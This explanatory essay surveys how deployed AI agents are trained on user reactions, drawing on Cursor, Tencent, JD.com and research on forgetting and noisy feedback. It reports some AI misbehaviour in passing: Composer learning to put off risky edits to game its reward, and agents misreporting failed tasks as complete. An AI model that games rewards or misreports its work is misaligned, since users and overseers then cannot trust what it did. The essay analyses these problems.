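Training on a new task can damage skills the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a shop teaches its agent about parcel lockers, the agent might become worse at handling exchanges. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and imitation. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested unrelated skills. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept far more of their old abilities.

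Their explanation is that a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts. Suppose a policy p sometimes succeeds, and training keeps only its successful actions in their original proportions. Of all the policies that always succeed, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from p, equal to −log P(success). In the broken-vase case, under p, the agent asks for a photo 80% of the time, pays at once 15% of the time and calls a colleague 5% of the time. If only paying at once is wrong, keeping the successes gives a policy that asks for a photo 94% of the time and calls a colleague 6% of the time, with a divergence from p of −log 0.85 ≈ 0.16. Copying an expert who always calls a colleague would succeed just as often, but with a divergence of −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

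The divergence between the old and new models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. The toy task also showed that reinforcement learning has no inherent advantage in limiting forgetting, because imitation forgot even less when Shenfeld and colleagues chose its labels to stay as close as possible to the original model.

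Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and traced it to on-policy data. Training a model on correct answers it had generated once, before training began, did not protect it from forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. This may help explain why Lauffer and colleagues' larger student got worse when trained on its own successes, since its runs also came from a fixed batch. However, Lauffer and colleagues measured coding performance, not forgetting.

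Later work has weakened the claim but not overturned it. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that older benchmarks hid the problem because models had probably seen similar material in their original training. They taught a model that handles images and text five newer tasks in sequence. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after each task was learned to 48.5% after all five. With imitation, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The loss with reinforcement learning was about half as large, but still serious for an agent in daily use.

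On-policy data doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information such as feedback or a worked solution. They trained a model this way on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its mathematics score first rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% under GRPO, but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category. Grading every token taught the model faster but also reinforced the teacher's errors and quirks.

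The advantage of on-policy practice is better established than the KL explanation for it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, with only six data points per comparison. Imitation can also be changed to reduce forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), mixing in data that stood in for earlier training and adding a small KL penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold, with no loss on the new task. A shop therefore has reason to prefer fresh, on-policy practice to plain cloning, but it has to retest old skills after every update with either method.

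### What a test environment can't supply

The coding experiments had the advantage that nobody has to answer the agent between the written problem and the final tests. With a copy of the order system, the shop could check the true outcome of a practice refund as exactly as tests check code, since it decides in advance what each made-up customer deserves. But the refund agent also needs a customer to talk to, and in practice that is usually another language model with a written goal.

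Ordinary assistant models are unusually easy to help when they play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the users' side of real chat logs and had it play the user in mathematics and coding conversations. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, solved 57.4% of the tasks with this simulator, compared with 74.6% when an ordinary assistant model played the user. The gap shows how much an agent's measured ability depends on which model plays the user. It doesn't prove that the new simulator is more like real users, since garbled requests would also lower the score.

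To compare simulated users with real people, Seshadri and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points, more than Zhang and colleagues' largest gain on the same benchmark, which was 5.8 points. A gain measured with one simulated user might well hold with another, but its size is hard to trust.

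More practice can't correct this kind of error. Suppose every simulated customer gives the right order number, but some real customers give a number from another shop. However many rounds of DAgger the developers run, the pool will contain no example of that mistake, and ε will look low because it is measured only on simulated situations. Jackson and colleagues were referring to the same difficulty when they said the person directing the work is the hardest part of coding to reproduce.

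The shop could collect the missing situations from real conversations without training the agent on customers' clicks or other reactions. It could let the agent serve a small number of customers under supervision and have clerks label the situations it reached, as in DAgger. The clerks' time would limit how much the agent could learn this way.

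## How does a deployed product turn user behaviour into training updates?

Clerks can label only a limited number of situations, but users respond to an agent's work continually, without being asked. They keep it or undo it, complain, ask again, buy something or leave. Developers can train on these responses by converting each one into a reward or by working out from it what the agent should have done. Cursor has described in some detail how it takes the first approach with Composer, its coding agent.

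### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer does most of its learning before deployment. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the deployed agent. Live learning then adjusts the model in the five-hour cycles that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026.

Each cycle starts on the user's computer, where code in the editor (instrumentation) records how people respond to Composer's work. Data pipelines carry those records to the training system. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula that turns these billions of tokens into rewards, but they say it depends partly on the edits Composer makes. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so much of the evidence arrives in time for the same cycle. The team expects this to change as agents work for hours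 in the background. Responses would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished piece of work.

Next, the training system updates all the model's weights to produce a candidate. The candidate could be worse than the baseline in ways the reward doesn't capture, so the team runs automatic tests on it, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median request is only 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. CursorBench also covers code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user. It should catch a general loss of coding skill, but is less likely to catch a change that hurts only customers whose work is very different from that of Cursor's engineers.

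If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the candidate behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The candidate then becomes the baseline for the next cycle.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the formula behind the updates, known as the policy gradient:

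∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J is the average reward, and R is the reward for taking action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ means the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. For each logged action, training computes the weight change that would make the action more likely, then multiplies it by the reward. An action with a positive reward therefore becomes more likely, and one with a negative reward becomes less likely. The update is the average of these products over all the logged actions.

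The formula holds only if π, the version being trained, chose those actions. Suppose the refund agent pays for a broken vase immediately in 15% of cases, and an update cuts this to 5%. The old logs contain three times as many immediate payments as the new version would make, so their average no longer gives the right update direction. Developers can correct for this by weighting each logged action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is one third for immediate payments. But these ratios multiply over a conversation. A ratio of 1.2 at every step grows to 38 after 20 steps, so a few conversations can dominate the update.

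Jackson and colleagues also say that training on old data risks reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping, which is another reason to keep cycles short. In its simulated training, Cursor even replaces the model's weights in the middle of a run, so the later tokens come from a newer version.

Fresh data is still noisy, because the formula is exact only on average. Suppose asking for a photo raises the share of customers who press "solved" from 76% to 78%. With n conversations for each of the two actions, the difference between the measured shares has a standard error of about 0.6/√n. The shop needs about 3,500 conversations of each kind, or 7,000 in all, before a 2-point difference is twice its standard error. A 1-point difference would take four times as many. If the agent pays at once in only 15% of conversations, the total needed for the 2-point difference doubles to about 14,000,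 because the rarer action has so few examples.

That is for a single decision, and a real update has to adjust all 20 steps using one click. In the test environment, the agent attempts each task several times, so GRPO can correct for the task's difficulty. A live customer sends a request once and gets one answer, so a click on "solved" may only mean that the request was easy.

### What the updates changed

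In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to different groups of users, normally chosen at random, and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues report that, for Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%.

Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. It has so many users that chance is an unlikely explanation, but outsiders can't check. It also omits the starting levels, so it isn't clear whether 2.28% means percentage points or a relative increase. Nor does it say how many updates separated the two versions, and a 2.28% gain would be remarkable after one update but modest after a hundred. That figure would also rise if Composer attempted easier edits. At one point Composer did learn to put off risky edits by asking questions, until the team changed the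 reward.

Tab is easier to analyse because it has a narrower choice, which is whether to show a suggestion and what to suggest. It runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

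0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withholding the rest. The reward used in production also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code. Cursor could instead have left the model unchanged and filtered its suggestions. In 2022, GitHub Copilot had a filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features of the context and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the model itself, which already had much more information about the code.

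The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. That is an improvement, but it probably came mostly from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

### Copying what the user kept

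A programmer who rejects a suggestion often then writes the right code, which a reward of −0.25 for the rejection does not use. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on this code at Tencent, the Chinese technology company.

When the model makes a suggestion, Echo records the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, then collects the code that is now between the two recorded parts. Another language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion. Further checks remove samples with faulty syntax, passwords or personal information. The completion model then learns to produce the remaining code through standard imitation learning. This method is similar to DAgger but costs less, because users supply the expert's labels as they work.

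Tencent tested this on live users of its CodeBuddy product, which more than 10,000 Tencent Cloud developers used every day. The training set had 50,000 examples from the product. Over five months of improvements to the method, the share of suggestions that these developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share accepted by users outside the company rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The model's share of all the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside, so the acceptance rate didn't go up just because the model showed fewer weak suggestions.

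The five-month figures compare one period with another, so changes in the developers' projects could explain some of the rise. The method also treats whatever the programmer left in place as correct. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that what was left may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn to suggest to everyone.

### Hindsight self-distillation

In a refund conversation, the customer's next message often explains what was wrong with the model's reply, though the conversation doesn't include a corrected version. Language models are good at using such a message once they have it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses that ability to train the model on its own earlier reply.

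Their method, hindsight self-distillation, works on three pieces of text: the conversation so far, x; the model's reply, y; and the user's next message, o. The same model scores each token of its reply twice, once with only x in its input and once with o added as a hint from the future. The training signal for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. This is the signal from on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is now the student after reading the user's reaction.

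In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gave the comma after YES a 60% probability before seeing the complaint and gives it 5% afterwards. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.60) ≈ −2.5, so training makes the model less likely to continue after the answer. The probability of YES might rise from 90% to 95%, a signal of about +0.05, so training barely changes it. A thumbs-down for the whole reply would have penalised the correct word along with the unwanted ones.

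The method also does little harm when the user changes the subject instead of giving feedback. In another example, the user asks for an email to a teammate. If the next message asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" get strongly negative signals. If the next message is "What is 27*4?", the signals are close to zero throughout the email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on logs of real conversations, not live traffic. They used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of public chat logs in which users react to the replies. From these they got about 50,000 examples, each containing a conversation, a reply and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the data was off-policy for the four smaller models in the experiment. The logs didn't include the propensities needed to correct for this, so the team used an approximation.

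The results were mostly positive but varied between models. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose much more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than 2 points on every measure. When the team replaced the selected conversations with a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

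A further test suggests that the useful information was in the users' reactions. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged replies, without using the messages that followed, cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of those replies came from an older, weaker model, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

The experiments on adapting to one person updated the model during the conversations, but language models played the users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. The model that played the user also judged the comparisons, so this is weak evidence about real people.

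The main limitation for the refund agent is that it learns only when the customer writes back. About 6,000 of the original 20,000 WildFeedback conversations had no second message, so they provided no training signal. A customer who leaves believing the money is on its way provides none either, even if the payment later fails. The method also treats the next message as guidance, whoever wrote it. If a fraudster replies that the shop promised a full refund, the agent may become more likely to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that the hint include principles for interpreting feedback.

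### Purchases and corrections at JD.com

A purchase is stronger evidence than a complaint, but it arrives late and doesn't show which part of the conversation led to it. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents LOFA, a method that combines purchases and complaints. It uses logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent that the Chinese retailer JD.com has deployed.

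The first stage uses about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model reads the recorded conversation and search results, then writes a new reply with a ranked list of products. Its reward depends on where it ranks the item the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and so on down to 0.29 for tenth. Leaving the item out scores 0, and a badly formatted reply gets −1. Because the requests are recorded, LOFA can generate five replies to each one and compare them using GRPO, whereas live use doesn't allow repeated attempts.

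The second stage uses customers' next messages. A language model sorts them into five types:

- criticism of a broken requirement
- a new requirement that the agent could have worked out for itself
- plain rejection
- a comparison between products
- a change of subject or an abandoned search

The pipeline discards the last type and writes a short explanation for each of the others. The shopping model then learns by hindsight distillation, with the customer's message and the explanation as the hint. New requirements that the agent could have guessed made up 5,413 of the 8,249 examples. Leaving them out of training hurt the second stage more than leaving out any other type.

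The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on sessions held out from training. For the last column, a judge model decided whether the new reply addressed the problem revealed in the customer's next message.

| Training | Bought item ranked first | Bought item in top ten | Problem resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Copying good logged replies | 28.7% | 60.3% | 40.6% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
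| Corrections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases mainly improved how the model ranked products, while training on corrections mainly improved how it handled complaints. The ranking gain is large compared with the sampling error expected from 698 sessions. The gain in resolved problems is about 5 points on 812 examples. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Training the model to copy logged replies again hurt performance, which LOFA attributes to the logs having no record of the agent's reasoning.

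None of these results came from a live test. Every ranking session ended in a purchase, so the results exclude people who bought nothing. Customers also chose after seeing the deployed agent's recommendations, which probably biases the reward towards products the agent already favoured. Ranking the bought item higher may increase sales, but only a trial with real customers could show that.

One of the published examples also raises doubts about the judge. A customer wanted men's outfits "that can be delivered today", and the deployed agent listed sets due to arrive tomorrow. The customer neither replied nor bought anything, which the pipeline counted as a rejection. After training, the model recommended sets from two of the same brands, this time described as eligible for 30-minute delivery. The judge marked the problem as resolved. The example includes no delivery data to support that description,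 so the judge could easily have accepted a wrong answer.

### Notes and hints

Online Experiential Learning, from Dong, Ye and colleagues, turns traces into written notes, then uses the notes to update the model's weights. It closely resembles hindsight distillation, except that the hint is a set of lessons from many earlier attempts instead of one user's reply. The developers' servers don't need access to the user's system, because the model only has to write one new reply at each point in a recorded trace.

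In tests on two small text games, the results depended heavily on what the notes contained. In Sokoban, training on lessons drawn from the traces raised a model's success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training with the raw traces as the hint raised it only to 7.8%. Lessons also worked better when they came from the model's own attempts. In Frozen Lake, a small model reached 31.1% with its own notes and 22.7% with those of a larger model, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it.

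Cursor has since used hints in Composer's main training. The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) that when the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and uses the model's response to the reminder as the teacher. The developers' system supplies the hint, so no user has to complain.

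*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward as well as a hint. A judge model reads the user's next message and votes on whether the agent's last action was good, bad or neutral. If the message also contains a usable correction, the judge rewrites it as a short hint for distillation. The two signals complement each other because nearly every message supports a vote but only some contain a correction. A bad hint can make training unstable, so the system prefers the candidate hint that keeps the teacher's likely next words closest to the student's, and it caps the size of each token's signal.

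The system starts a training step after every 16 samples, a tiny batch compared with Cursor's billions of tokens. That was enough because the users were language models with simple, consistent tastes, such as a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. When three of these users shared one model, the combined method learned their preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. With a separate model for each user, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, while Mem0, a tool that stores notes about the user without changing the weights, took 15.1. Stored notes, which a shop can delete, therefore did about as well as training for learning one user's tastes.

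## How well do users' reactions show whether the task was done?

The updates at Cursor, Tencent and JD.com all rely on users reacting differently to good and bad work, but this assumption is often only partly true. The damage that misleading reactions do in training depends on which signal the developers choose, which users respond, and how often the agent succeeds.

### What each signal covers

| Signal | Attempts it covers | Delay | Typical error |
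|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or reaction button | Few | Seconds to minutes | Only some users bother |
| Acceptance of a suggestion | Nearly all that users see | Seconds | Users accept before checking |
| Edits kept | Every edit | An hour or more | Nobody has looked at the edit yet |
| Follow-up message | Conversations that continue | Minutes | Most messages contain no verdict |
| Purchase | Shopping tasks | Minutes to days | The buyer saw only what the agent showed |
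| Silence | Everyone else | Needs a cut-off time | It can mean success or failure |
| Final state of a database | Tasks that leave a record | Seconds to days | The check covers only what the record holds |

Database records don't depend on anyone's mood or attention, but many tasks don't leave a useful record. The shop can look up whether it paid a refund, but not whether its agent explained the returns policy correctly.

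*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart emojis that people add to a chatbot's replies. Although these are sparse, a large service collects enough of them. Their meaning is clear, and they correlate with users coming back. But users can return for many reasons, including flattery, so this correlation is weak evidence of whether the chatbot did any particular task.

Written follow-ups are more common but harder to interpret. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT models. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. The results differ partly because Liu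 and colleagues counted a rephrased request, or a request for a missing detail, as negative feedback. Their sample was also tiny. Both studies found that praise is rare, so a developer who trains only on praised work will discard nearly all of the agent's good work.

### Who responds, how late, and to what

Suppose the shop asks every customer for a rating, and everyone who replies is honest. If 10% of the 7,000 well-served customers reply and 30% of the 3,000 badly served ones do, the shop gets 700 good ratings and 900 bad ones. The measured success rate would be 44%, while the true rate is 70%. If a shorter form then doubled the reply rate among well-served customers only, the measured rate would rise to 61% without any change in the agent.

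This response bias also affects what the agent learns. If customers who get an exchange say thank you more often than those who get a refund, most of the accepted traces will be about exchanges. In the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

Confirmation can also come late. The bank confirms a refund five days after the chat, and at Cursor's pace the agent would have gone through 24 updates by then, leaving the trace badly off-policy. The shop could train sooner by treating a refund as successful if it has heard nothing, but it would then count every payment that later failed as a success.

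Even a prompt and honest complaint may not show which action caused the problem. If the agent opens the wrong order at step 3, the customer may not notice until step 18. Liu and colleagues assign each piece of feedback to the model's latest reply, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. The hindsight method from Kleine Buening and colleagues scores only the reply just before the user's message, so it would adjust the wording at step 17 without correcting the mistake at step 3.

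### How many accepted attempts really succeeded?

Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the reward signal accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Out of N attempts, the signal accepts saN successes and (1 − s)fN failures. The share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded is therefore

sa / (sa + (1 − s)f).

A signal with a = 0.6 and f = 0.03 misses many successes but accepts few failures. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the share of accepted attempts that are successes is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.009), or about 98%. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.027), or about 69%. Nearly a third of the attempts the agent learns from are then failures, even though users react to successes and failures in the same way as before.

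The formula is easier to reason about as odds. Among accepted attempts, the odds of success are

s/(1 − s) × a/f.

A user's acceptance multiplies the existing odds that the agent did the task by a/f, which is 20 here. If a equals f, users' reactions provide no information, and if a is smaller than f, acceptance is evidence that the agent failed.

The shop's "solved" button accepts every success (a = 1) and 20% of failures (f = 0.2), because 600 of the 3,000 badly served customers press it. At a success rate of 70%, 92% of the accepted conversations are real successes. If 1,000 customers ask about parcel lockers, which the agent handles correctly only 10% of the time, the button accepts 100 successes and 180 failures, so only 36% of the accepted conversations are successes. Live learning is supposed to help most in unfamiliar situations like this, but the feedback is least reliable there.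 To reach 95% at a success rate of 10%, the shop would need an f of about 0.35% if a were 0.6.

A developer can't calculate f from reactions alone. To measure a 3% rate with a standard error of half a point, the shop would have to find about 1,200 conversations that had failed and count how many the signal accepted. The rates may also change with the task, since customers may be more patient with a difficult request.

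Training can make the problem worse over time. If learning from accepted failures lowers the agent's success rate (s), the next batch of accepted attempts contains a larger share of failures, even if users still accept the same fractions of successes (a) and failures (f). With a = 0.6 and f = 0.03, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded falls to 51% once the agent succeeds only 5% of the time.

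### Nightly learning over 127 simulated lives

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how such errors build up over many updates. It used simulated users, with small Qwen3 models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) as agents. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted, along with recent ones from earlier days. Kongsilp calls an agent's whole history a life and ran 127 lives, most lasting 14 days and the longest a year.

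The experiments compared five judges:

- The true outcome, as scored by the benchmark.
- The user's stated verdict. A fixed rule used the kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it couldn't misread the words.
- The agent's own review of its attempt.
- The agent's own review, with the user's words included.
- A separate small model that read the request and the user's reaction, but never saw the result. Training didn't change this reader during a life.

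Most of the lives used WebShop, the simulated shopping site. The table gives the average score out of 100 on held-out shopping tasks after 14 days, usually over five lives. The plain users stayed silent 20% of the time and otherwise reacted directly to the outcome. The realistic users could also be vague, move on without comment or politely give up.

| Judge | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
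| No learning | Plain | 14.2 |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 |
| Own review | Plain | 27.0 |
| Own review with user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Separate reader, first version | Plain | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, second version | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, third version | Realistic | 45.1 |

Agents that judged themselves improved quickly and then lost most of their gains. Those using only their own review averaged 55 on day 7, close to the 62 averaged by agents trained on true outcomes, but fell to 27 a week later. Five agents that also read the user's words continued for a year, peaking at 52 around day 6 and ending at 5. An agent trained on true outcomes ended the year at 61. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

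Between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failures, which fits the cycle in which bad lessons lower s. But the share of failures was only weakly related to how well a self-judged life went. Unlike the agents trained on true outcomes, self-judging agents could also retry rejected attempts and trained on comparisons between the two tries. This extra training may have caused some of the decline.

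### Polite failures and scarce lessons

The second version of the separate reader could give a failed task a high score when the user was polite. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave the failed attempt its top score, with 92% confidence, and the attempt became a lesson.

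In three of the five lives with this reader, the agent learned from one, two or three such attempts on the first night. Scores in those three lives fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57. Agents using a separate reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single bad one could do this much damage.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored only those that were. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also accepted fewer genuine approvals, with 59% of plain acceptances accepted, down from 70%. Four of the five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite give-up on the first night.

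Performance in the four surviving lives then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Their lessons were still mostly correct, with failures making up only 2% to 10%, but they got only about two lessons a day. Agents trained on true outcomes got 20 or 21 a day and stayed near 62. Kongsilp doesn't know why performance fell, and suggests testing whether it also falls for an agent trained on true outcomes but limited to two lessons a day. Repetition could be part of the cause, because each night's training reuses the 150 most recent examples. At two lessons a day, those take about three weeks to replace, so the agent keeps training on the same few purchases.

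Across 97 of the 14-day records, final scores tended to be lower when the share of failures among the lessons was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the records by score exactly reversed their ranking by failure share.) Excluding the agents trained on true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an agent that has collapsed can produce only failures, which raises the failure share among its later lessons.

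The first night gives better evidence, because all the agents started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives with a separate reader, the agent learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven lives ended between 0 and 3, and none of the other 13 collapsed.

In these results, the agent mainly learned to finish a purchase, which is an unusually simple skill. Before training, it usually ran out of steps before buying anything, and made a purchase in only 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it made a purchase in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. Because the skill is so simple, a few examples could teach or destroy it. A large agent that already finishes its tasks may be much less fragile.

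The simulated users also limit the conclusions, because Kongsilp decided how often they would give up politely. Real people may be less polite. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. About 15% of their messages were polite, compared with 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. Kongsilp used a different model for the customers, so these figures don't show how far off the study's rate of polite failures is. Kongsilp also wrote the third reader's instructions after seeing the second reader fail, and included an example almost identical to the loafers message.

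### Outcomes the customer can't see

The WebShop users knew whether the purchase was right, but the reader misread their reactions. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the users, played by Gemini 3 Flash, were themselves mistaken. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the user can't see, and the benchmark checks the final state of that database. In one conversation, a user asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the user thanked it and said they needed nothing else. The third reader correctly interpreted this as approval, so the failed attempt became a lesson.

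Before any training, Kongsilp measured how often the reader accepted successes and failures. In the retail tasks, it accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. In the airline tasks, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 18% of retail tasks and 25% of airline tasks. Putting these rates into the formula gives

0.18 × 0.50 / (0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.06) ≈ 65%

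for retail and

0.25 × 0.06 / (0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.30) ≈ 6%

for airline. Choosing airline conversations at random would have given 25%, so the customer's approval was evidence of failure. The estimate is rough, because the reader accepted only 34 conversations across all domains and three model sizes. A likely reason for the reversal is that the right answer in some airline tasks is to refuse the request, and few customers are grateful for a refusal. The refund agent has the same problem whenever it correctly turns down a customer who is owed nothing.

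During training, 80% of the accepted conversations were failures. The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days when it trained on users' reactions, and from 23% to 13% when it trained on true outcomes. With three lives each, this difference could be chance. The airline result is clearer because all three agents trained on true outcomes ended at 35%, while those trained on reactions averaged 2%.

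About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, because the agents succeeded there more often. The larger agents trained on true outcomes improved from 28% to 35% on those tasks, but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they never practised. Kongsilp did not run an untrained agent alongside them on this benchmark, so the cause isn't certain, but the results suggest that a perfectly accurate signal can narrow an agent's skills if most of the lessons it produces come from one kind of task.

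Real people can also miss failures. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 τ²-bench conversations without seeing the outcome. The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate for the whole sample (57.3%). Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness also had almost no relationship to success. The raters only read the conversations and had no money or travel plans at stake. With 40 conversations, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the result rules out a strong signal from satisfaction in this sample, but not a weak one.

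A language model judge given only the conversation did little better than chance at separating successes from failures. When the judge was also given the task, the agent's tool calls, and instructions to check whether the agent had solved the problem, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. The shop's order system already records what its agent looked up and paid, so the shop could use those records alongside what customers write.

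Database checks can be wrong too. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The agent passed the check in about 64% of its conversations with people. These rates imply that about 62% of the conversations people called successful had passed, which is no better than choosing conversations at random.

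Zhou and colleagues blame the check, which can reject a valid alternative solution and doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a completed task. Similarly, a bank's confirmation can show a shop that a refund arrived, but not whether the customer was owed it. There may also have been errors that the participants couldn't see, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

People's judgments sometimes reflect whether the task was done. In *AURA* (2025), participants compared conversations from two retail agents that had the same score for interaction quality but completed 15% and 36% of their tasks. Task completion strongly predicted which conversations participants preferred. But an agent's account of its work can mislead users. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found that simulated users often thought failed computer tasks were complete, in some cases because the agent had misreported the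 result.

### Training on real chat logs

Public chat logs contain real users' reactions but no independent record of whether each task was done, so researchers can't use them to measure a and f. Researchers can still use the logs to test whether training on the reactions improves a model, and the evidence is mixed.

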